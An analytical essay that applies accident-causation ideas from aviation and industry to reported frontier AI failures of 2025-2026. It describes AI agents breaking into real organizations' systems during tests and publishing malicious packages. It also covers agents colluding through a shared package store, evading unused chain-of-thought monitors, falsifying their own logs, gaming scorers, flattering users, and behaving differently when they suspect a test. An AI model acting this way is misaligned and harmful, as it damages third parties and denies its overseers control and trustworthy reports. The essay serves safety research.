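Nuclear power has a regulator and calculations similar to aviation's, but it lacks comparable operating experience. About 400 commercial reactors were operating in 2011. Even if all of them had run without failure since the mid-1950s, they would have accumulated only about 200 million hours. Their designs also vary widely, and builders adapt each plant to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how different those reactors were from others. Downer points out that if such differences make the accidents irrelevant to other plants, they also make years of safe operation at one plant irrelevant to others. Adopting all of the FAA's procedures would therefore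 not give a nuclear regulator the knowledge the FAA has gained from experience.

Downer's test case within aviation is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had a new wing shape, new alloys and an unusual cruising height. The 14 that entered service made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000. That is 20 per million flights, more than 20 times the rate of the oldest 737s. But a rate based on one crash is very uncertain. An aircraft as safe as those 737s would have had about a 4% chance of at least one fatal crash in the same number of flights, so the record is decent evidence that Concorde was more dangerous but weak evidence of how much more.

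Some critics think Downer's approach demands too much certainty. Downer quotes the historian Edward Constant, who said that "most of our stuff works most of the time" whatever philosophers say about the limits of tests. Downer accepts this for ordinary engineering. He replies that a requirement of one failure in a billion hours rules out even the small errors that ordinary engineering can tolerate, and his argument is stronger on this point.

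Fly-by-wire controls and composite materials (fibres set in resin) are harder for Downer's theory to explain. Both were major changes, and the aircraft with fly-by-wire have the lowest accident rates. Downer answers that military aircraft had used both for decades before airliners did. But he also says military aircraft are radical in design and far less reliable than airliners. If lessons from such different machines carried over, new designs need not resemble old ones as closely as his theory requires. He cites a study by Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi, which found that many aviation engineers saw the move to composites as a radical innovation, and he takes this as a sign of the industry's caution. That reply is too easy, because if every change that turns out well counts as small, no evidence could count against the theory.

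Tests can also do more than Downer's argument implies. The Boeing 787's wing, made largely of composites, failed a ground test before the aircraft's first flight. Aerospace Testing International reports that layers of the material had separated in a way that computer models may not capture. Boeing changed the design, and in March 2010 the aircraft withstood 150% of the greatest load expected in service. Engineers had found and fixed the fault without a crash. This shows that tests can replace some service experience, though it doesn't prove that no other fault remained.

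These objections weaken the argument but do not refute it. An industry can make technical failures extremely rare if it uses a design heavily and changes it slowly enough for old lessons to stay relevant. Good tests and experience from related machines allow it to change the design faster than Downer suggests, though nobody has measured how much faster. Rules copied from aviation will not produce the same reliability in an industry that has neither the experience nor the stable designs.

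A stable design does not protect against careless work either. In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, even though engineers already knew how to fasten a panel to an aircraft. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* calls it an anomaly "with ominous implications" that such a simple and preventable error in manufacturing or maintenance had endangered a flight.

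## What has caused the failures of frontier AI so far?

Several of the best-documented failures in frontier AI began when somebody made the simple mistake of leaving an internet connection open in a test environment. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had found such a connection during tests of their hacking skills and had broken into the systems of real organizations.

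It helps to sort such incidents by whether the cause lay in the model or other equipment, in a person's action, or in an organization, and by whether the people responsible failed to apply a known precaution. One incident can have several causes, as the DC-10 crash did. Incidents can be sorted this way only where somebody has published an explanation, so the cases are few and are not a random sample.

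### Two chatbots in 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward the model during training, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The failure was organizational as well as technical. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because its other results looked good. Researchers at Anthropic had shown in 2023 that training on human ratings can reward flattery, so research on the hazard had already been published, as it had for most of the chemical accidents.

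xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, blamed two failures on things outside the model. In May 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. According to xAI, somebody had changed the bot's standing instructions without authorization and bypassed the company's review of such changes. xAI promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring. In July the bot praised Hitler and echoed other extremist material, and xAI traced this to a software update that had been live for 16 hours and had made the bot imitate the posts it was answering. Reviewing and testing a change before release is ordinary practice in software, so both cases look like adoption failures. Only xAI's word supports either explanation, however.

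### Four intrusions by Claude

Anthropic published far more evidence in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each of the four incidents, a version of its model Claude was doing a "capture the flag" exercise built by an outside firm, Irregular. The model had to break into a fictional organization's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. The filters that normally block hacking were off because the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do.

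The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible, so it tried to end the exercise. The command for ending it failed because of another misconfiguration, this one in Anthropic's software. The model tried seven more times. It also took control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model had used up its text allowance.

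Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its session failing to find the flag on the intended target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. Four runs attacked this company, and in the most aggressive run the model downloaded users' data and apparently deleted an account. Its chain of thought, the text it generates while working through a task, described the website and its users as real. Anthropic's researchers later replayed the run and interrupted it with questions. The model answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had permission to enter the system, but when asked who had granted that permission, it admitted every time that it had none.

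An unreleased research model lost its target when the test system shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet, ran a long series of checks and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then broke into a neighbouring system. When it came across a real company's name, it declared the company out of bounds and stopped. This may have been lucky, because when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the name, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of the replays.

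Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. This took well over a thousand steps, many of them spent trying to get an email address, a phone number and the money to pay for the number. Fifteen systems installed the package before PyPI removed it within the hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter the firm's live database. Early in the run, the model had written in its chain of thought that PyPI's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet" and that an upload to the real site would not be okay. One step later it concluded that everything was simulated, and it never seriously reconsidered.

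### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gave a first account of three of the incidents and described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). On that view, the models had been misinformed, and it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of the exercise. In September the company withdrew this judgment. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed. It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

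The change rests mainly on experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the run, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had recognized such signs in about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed the point at which it was about to commit to its plan, and inserted stronger evidence that the site was real. The model then acknowledged this possibility in its chain of thought in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, yet it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of them. Only a flat statement that the site was on the public internet reliably kept it from uploading the package there. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped it 90% of the time if given immediately before the next step, but 40% if given three steps earlier.

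These are replays of a few runs, graded largely by other language models. The researchers also warn that some of the misbehaviour may only continue what was already in the transcript. Still, the replays are good evidence against the July explanation. If the model had acted only because it was misinformed, better information should have changed what it did.

The misconfiguration mattered as well. Anthropic thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed as intended. But a different model might also have avoided the worst of them. When Anthropic handed Mythos 5's run to Claude Opus 5 at the point of commitment, Opus 5 declined to take the next step every time, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of replays. (This covers a single step, so Opus 5 might have gone astray later.)

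A British case separates the model's behavior from misconfiguration better than any replay does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gives models internet access in some tests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and found that agents, AI models working by themselves, had taken sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The model was again Mythos 5. The connection was not misconfigured, so misconfiguration cannot explain what the model did with it.

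### Could anyone have prevented them?

In July Anthropic listed measures that could have prevented the incidents involving the open internet connection, or made them less likely: checking every route to the internet before the tests began, watching the logs as the tests ran, and reading more of the transcripts afterwards. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admitted that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. It had spent the spring hardening its own systems and had overlooked evaluations, especially those built by other firms. Ross McKerchar argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that security basics three decades old still decide the outcome of such cases. He works for Sophos, which sells security products, but Anthropic's list supports his claim.

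It is less clear whether anyone could have prevented the recklessness. Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in its reports on earlier models. It also had early versions of some training exercises that gave the model an impossible task and rewarded it for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and its alignment test scores were only slightly worse, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers dropping the exercises a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with a broader set of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

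The exercises existed, but at the time there was little evidence that they worked and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy, so calling this an adoption failure would be too harsh. By contrast, anyone can see what a guard on a printing press does.

T2 Laboratories is a closer comparison. Its owners did not know about the second reaction, but available tests would have revealed it. Before the incidents, Anthropic had tools for simulating awkward situations but had never used them to try a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. When it did, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. However, a suitable test is much easier to think of after an accident, and there was no standard method comparable to a HAZOP that would have led the testers to this one. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still took severely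 harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs in the simulation. It was designed to provoke misbehaviour, so these are not rates for ordinary use. They do show that developers can reduce the problem but, because of a knowledge gap, cannot yet eliminate it.

### The same tester, other companies' models

Meta's case came to light on 5 August 2026. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access and that the model had exploited a security flaw in a third party's service. The model was reportedly Muse Spark 1.1. Meta would not give further details of what the model had done, according to a radio interview published by WUWM (2026).

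Google's Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. The break-ins became public in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them and Google confirmed the details. The models reportedly took no information from those systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

One firm, Irregular, built the tests for all three companies, so these cases are not independent evidence that each company made the same mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that several of its customers were involved in one case, where a model strayed to a site with a similar name. The misconfiguration may therefore be closer to one fault that surfaced repeatedly, like a defective part that a supplier sells to several aircraft makers. However, the models came from different developers, and all of them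 attacked real systems once those systems were reachable. Without Meta's and Google's transcripts, outsiders cannot tell whether those companies' models ignored evidence, as Mythos 5 did, or had no good evidence.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking problems, 198 of which its models had never solved. Thousands of agents were supposed to work on these problems in isolation. Instead, some of them used a shared store of software packages as a message board, reached the internet through previously unknown flaws rather than a connection somebody had left open, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

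Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated how the agents behaved in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Many of the agents had been given impossible problems and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and their chains of thought show that they recognized the attack as out of bounds. The effort was also pointless, because the agents believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

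OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several kinds of causes. The previously unknown software flaws were technical failures and, taken alone, knowledge gaps. Some of the misalignment also fits both descriptions. Elaborate cheating and unauthorized messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training had reinforced the cheating. Developers have known for a decade that models learn to cheat for rewards, but they have no reliable way to stop it.

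The organizational causes are easier to judge. OpenAI had software that monitored models' chains of thought, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In late May, one team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. When the package store broke down in early July, the managers handling the problem did not know what those messages meant. Staff rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the agents' message board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July. These six weeks closely resemble what Turner called an incubation period, and the missed warnings were an adoption failure.

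### The incidents side by side

| Incident | Model or other equipment | Action of a person | Organization | Known precaution not applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training rewarded flattery | None reported | Launch despite testers' doubts | Yes, a test for flattery |
| Grok, May 2025 | None reported | Unauthorized change to instructions | Review that staff could bypass | Yes, enforced review |
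| Grok, July 2025 | Faulty software update | None reported | Little published | Yes, testing before release |
| Claude, four intrusions, 2026 | Biased reasoning, recklessness | Misconfigured tests | No check of the connection, no live monitoring | Yes for containment, partly for behaviour |
| Gemini and Muse Spark, 2026 | Attacks on real systems | Misconfigured tests | Little published | Yes for containment |
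| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Cheating, unauthorized cooperation, unknown software flaws | None reported | Monitors not running, warnings not passed on | Yes for monitoring, partly for behaviour |
| AISI test, July 2026 | Unsanctioned action | None reported | Safeguards deliberately reduced | Unclear |

Some of these entries could be classified differently. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, which makes it as much an organizational factor as a person's slip. ICAO's "total system" approach also covers this kind of failure between organizations.

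A known precaution was available in six of the seven rows, which suggests that neglect contributed to many of the failures. Known methods could have prevented most of the harm, but the misalignment behind it remains partly a knowledge gap. In the 2026 cases, most of the precautions would have contained the model or detected its misbehavior without making it behave any better. The balance between neglect and missing knowledge may also reflect who wrote the explanations. A company can describe a misconfiguration briefly and fix it quickly, so it has a strong incentive to prefer that explanation to a fault in its product that it does not fully understand. Anthropic's July account favored that kind of explanation until further work changed it.

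### Is a reckless model equipment or an operator?

The table classes the model as equipment. In aviation, the aircraft is the equipment and the pilot operates it, but an AI agent fills both roles. A company builds it as a product, yet during a test it receives instructions, weighs evidence and chooses the next step, as a pilot does. Anthropic's terms for what went wrong, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", would fit in the NACA committee's list of pilots' failings.

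The choice changes the statistics completely. The four Claude intrusions can yield four different main causes, depending on the rule for choosing one.

| Rule | Main cause of all four intrusions |
|---|---|
| The model is equipment, and its behaviour comes first | Technical failure |
| The model is the operator, and its behaviour comes first | Operator error |
| The first departure from the plan comes first | Human error in setting up the tests |
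| The failure to check comes first | Organizational factor |

Journalists have mostly followed the third rule. The subheading of Kerns's article on Gemini reads "The details point to human error on this one." The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also names the misconfiguration as the cause, although the assessment it reports on had just moved away from that view.

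There are two good reasons to prefer the first rule. The first is that copies of a model share their faults. A reckless pilot's colleague might have acted differently in the same cockpit, but a model's mistake recurs across its copies, as it does with a badly designed part. For example, four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. Of the 533 agents active on OpenAI's message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. The second reason is that the people who can correct the fault also built the model.

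But the model differs from a cargo door in ways that favour the second rule. Nobody can point to a defective component. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The model's behaviour also depends heavily on what it has just read, much as a pilot's behaviour depends on the last message from the tower. A few of OpenAI's agents refused to take part in the attack after reading the same message board as the others, one of them because it judged the attack "clearly unethical".

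Rasmussen's point that an operator's reasons are hard to reconstruct applies less to a model, because researchers can put the model back in the same situation and change one detail. Anthropic's researchers did almost exactly that with Mythos 5, whereas no investigator can do it with a pilot who has died. An investigator who concludes only that "the model was reckless" has therefore stopped too early.

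Analysts need to state whichever rule they choose. Otherwise, the share of AI accidents attributed to "human error" will depend on whether the person classifying them thinks of an AI agent as a machine or as an employee.

### What incident collections can count

Seven rows are too few to show what share of failures each cause accounts for, and the large public collections are not much help yet. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm, mostly from the press. In its incident 1679, from May 2026, a Lyft driver allegedly used an AI-generated picture of spilled food to claim a $75 damage fee. In another, 12,000 live passwords and access keys allegedly ended up in training data. Each counts as one incident, just as an attack by 700 agents might. A percentage calculated from such a collection would mostly reflect the misuse and malfunction of everyday products, so readers could learn little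 from it about frontier models.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in news reports and summarizes them with AI. It has at least two entries for the Meta case, both dated 6 August 2026, so it counts one event more than once. The entries also conflict on the outcome. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered another company's internal systems and so harmed property, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage. The monitor also applies the label "hazard" to a plan by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for keeping agents under control, in OECD's *Google DeepMind Unveils AI Control Roadmap* (2026).

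The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. For causes, it records whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intended, and whether the harm came before or after the system's release. This is a useful start, but the scheme has no separate category for organizations and does not record whether anyone knew of a precaution, so even perfect classification would leave both questions in the table above unanswered.

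Incident collections also miss incidents that nobody reports. Anthropic found its first three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 test runs, and the two victims it could reach at first had noticed nothing. That search missed the fourth incident, and a later search covered about 481 million transcripts. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google's case stayed out of public view for about four months. METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents acting against their developers' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A jump in recorded incidents in 2026 could therefore mean that models became more dangerous, that companies started looking for incidents, or both.

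### Who investigates?

No investigator comparable to the NTSB, which is independent of the airlines and manufacturers it examines and publishes its own findings on cause, examined any of these incidents. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and saw more than a thousand transcripts, but they had six days on its premises. OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how OpenAI had responded. They could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but could say little about the organizational causes, for which the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account.

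The investigators also had reason to doubt their evidence. Some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such falsifications, all of which appeared to be small tests. There was so much text that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught them.

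Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. It is still voluntary for the company. In August 2026, a letter published on a U.S. Senate website called for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose such incidents, and described "misconfigurations" as unacceptable when the stakes are so high.

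## How far along do researchers think frontier AI is?

Researchers disagree widely about how far frontier AI has shifted from technical to organizational failures, even though they have studied much the same failures. Some think the field has barely reached the start of that shift, because nobody can explain or predict what a trained model will do. Others think the conduct of AI companies already matters most. Several writers on system safety reject the idea of a shift because they think technical and organizational causes act together from the beginning.

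### Alchemy and steam engines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare AI research to alchemy in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Alchemists had recipes that sometimes worked, but no theory to predict which ones would. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers similarly know a lot about training but very little about what it produces. Developers choose the data and the training method, and training then sets billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read like a blueprint. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this ignorance to be fatal once AI surpasses people, because nobody would survive to learn from the failure, whereas aviation got its rule about oval windows only because people survived to examine the wrecks of the Comets.

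More cautious experts also describe a gap in knowledge. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, quotes the first *International AI Safety Report*, in which 96 experts concluded that the best technical methods often have "highly significant limitations and no quantitative risk estimation or guarantees" of the kind available in other dangerous industries. American regulators can ask for a billion flight-hours between failures of a critical system, but nobody can offer a comparable figure for a frontier model. Almost two years later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AISI wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that "alignment is not solved" and that developers still cannot guarantee their systems will behave as intended.

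In the 1990s, Nancy Leveson compared ordinary software to high-pressure steam engines. Those engines spread in the early nineteenth century because they were smaller and more powerful than James Watt's. Their boilers often exploded, since builders had learned how to make the engines before they understood why boilers fail. Leveson thought engineers were putting computers in charge of dangerous machinery with a similarly limited understanding of the risks.

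Her comparison only partly supports the idea of a knowledge gap, because the history of steamboat boilers, the usual example of an immature technology, also includes a good deal of neglect. Boiler explosions killed Americans for decades before Congress passed an effective law on inspecting and testing boilers in 1852.

### Models that suspect a test

The best recent evidence for the alchemy comparison concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. In 96% of AISI's test runs on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognize tests may appear harmless during an evaluation and act differently after release. Aircraft engineers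 don't have this problem, because a wing bends the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

The 96% figure needs careful reading, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. Other measurements ask different questions:

| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test | about 29% |
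| Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Audit transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice | 32%, 35% and 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | AISI's runs in which the model considered that it might be in an evaluation | 96% |

The first row comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, and the next two from Anthropic's own figures, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The 29% and 96% figures don't show a trend, because the testers and the tests differed. The like-for-like change is from 36% to 43%. But the Institute for Security and Technology adds that evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy, where false reassurance would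 do the most damage.

Telling a model that it is being tested may change what it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%. This is one task and a couple of days' work, which peralice calls very tentative, but the difference between the two models is large. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2.

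A model can also use the belief that it is being tested to justify bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated copies of the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If they are right, awareness of testing has made good test results weaker evidence than they used to be, without doing the same to bad ones.

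Even organizations with close access to the models have trouble interpreting good results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognized the test, and researchers who can't tell which can't claim to understand the models.

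Progress in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is the main evidence on the other side. Anthropic's 43% figure depends on it. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge model scored whether signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to something it did. This method can detect awareness that a model never puts into words, and alchemists had nothing like it. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For now, such tools seem better at detecting what is happening inside a model than at predicting how it will behave as a result.

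"Alchemy" is therefore too harsh a description of the field today, but researchers still don't fully understand why models behave as they do. This gap in knowledge does not necessarily cause most of the harm. In most of the documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, somebody had also failed to apply a known precaution.

### The Uber crash of 2018

People who think organizational failure already matters most start from that neglect. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) made an early version of this case in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, arguing that attention to the hazards of the technology is not enough and calling safety culture one of the most important human factors in preventing an AI catastrophe. In a strong safety culture, people treat safety as one of their main goals rather than as a constraint on their work. But the paper also discussed AI systems that escape human control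 as a separate risk, and did not claim that organizations are the whole problem.

Their successors often cite the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the safety driver at the wheel was looking at her phone. The NTSB found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time it changed the classification. Uber's developers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had also disabled the car's factory emergency braking while their own system was driving, and had built in a one-second delay before hard braking to reduce false alarms.

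As with the DC-10, which cause gets the blame depends on the stop rule. Prosecutors charged the driver. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes the driver's role as a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. People make poor backups for automation because their attention drifts when they are not in control.

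This was a clear adoption failure, because the car already had emergency brakes and Uber had earlier put two people in each test vehicle before cutting the crew to one. In a 2022 analysis of the crash, the psychologist Carl Macrae sorted its sources of risk into structural, organizational, technological, epistemic and cultural. His list doesn't rank organizational sources above technological ones, so it supports the case for organizational failure less directly than people who cite it may assume.

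The crash is also an imperfect guide to frontier AI. Investigators could trace the crash to specific software decisions that Uber could reverse, such as the one-second delay. Anthropic could not find such a root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so even a company with an excellent safety culture would have had no equivalent setting to change.

*Unsafe at any AUC* extends the case from one crash to six organizational habits, including constant rushing, hostility to bad news and pushing responsibility down to operators. It concludes that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment". One of its AI examples fits that conclusion less neatly. Developers of a healthcare model used past spending to measure how sick patients were. Because Americans spend less on the care of Black patients with the same conditions, the model underestimated those patients' needs. The developers had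 explicitly worried about bias and still missed it, which makes them more like the owners of T2 than like managers who ignore a warning. The paper also picks its disasters after the fact, as Turner did.

Newer evidence concerns outside checks on AI companies. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic, for the first time, released a model without testing by the institute. This looks like a neglected precaution, though it's unclear what a test would have found, especially if the model had recognized that it was being tested. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but removed nothing. Still, readers can't tell how many reviews a company with such a right has blocked.

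### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Competing models misbehave at substantially different rates, which suggests that ignorance common to the whole field does not cause most misbehaviour. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

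| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

(The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the test.)

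The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so at least one developer can apparently limit cheating in a way that others have not. The others aren't necessarily negligent. If OpenAI has an effective method and keeps it secret, its rivals don't know how to do the same. Unlike the lessons of an air crash, which reach every manufacturer, an effective training method may stay inside one company.

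The results for Google's models make secrecy a less convincing explanation. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Gray Swan dates its reports on the two models only six days apart, and nothing obvious stops one Google team from learning from another. Perhaps the method takes a lot of resources, works less well on some kinds of model, or had a lower priority for one of them, but the table can't separate these possibilities. Gemini 3.8 Flash is harder to interpret because it belongs to an earlier series. Comparing models from before and after a company adopts a particular method would be more informative.

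Telling a model not to cheat is a simple precaution that anyone can try. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested it on 22 models with 23 hacking tasks and three versions of the instructions. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, a large improvement for a few sentences of text, so a company that leaves them out is neglecting something useful. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest version, and the instructions increased cheating in four models, which makes them a less reliable safeguard than a guard on a printing press.

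The low scores may also understate cheating, since Fable 5.2 cheated far less when peralice told it about the test. In another benchmark that peralice helped to run, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, while Gray Swan measured 4.1% for both. If two tests disagree that much about the same pair of models, small differences in either ranking mean little. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is probably too big for test awareness alone to explain, which tentatively suggests that much of today's everyday cheating is avoidable. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of it they have knowingly left in place.

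### Causes that act together

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, would object to ranking models by their scores. Following Leveson, he argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including the model, its users, the organization and the setting. A model can at most be reliable, and reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate face-recognition system is still unsafe if someone uses it to persecute a minority. A weather model that often errs can be safe in aviation, because pilots get fresh measurements and train for surprises. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether technical or organizational failure comes first.

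Experiments with groups of agents give this argument some support. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% did even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A low cheating rate for a single agent therefore does not show that a team of them will rarely cheat. The cheating results partly from the model's readiness to copy and partly from a person's decision to let agents see one another's work.

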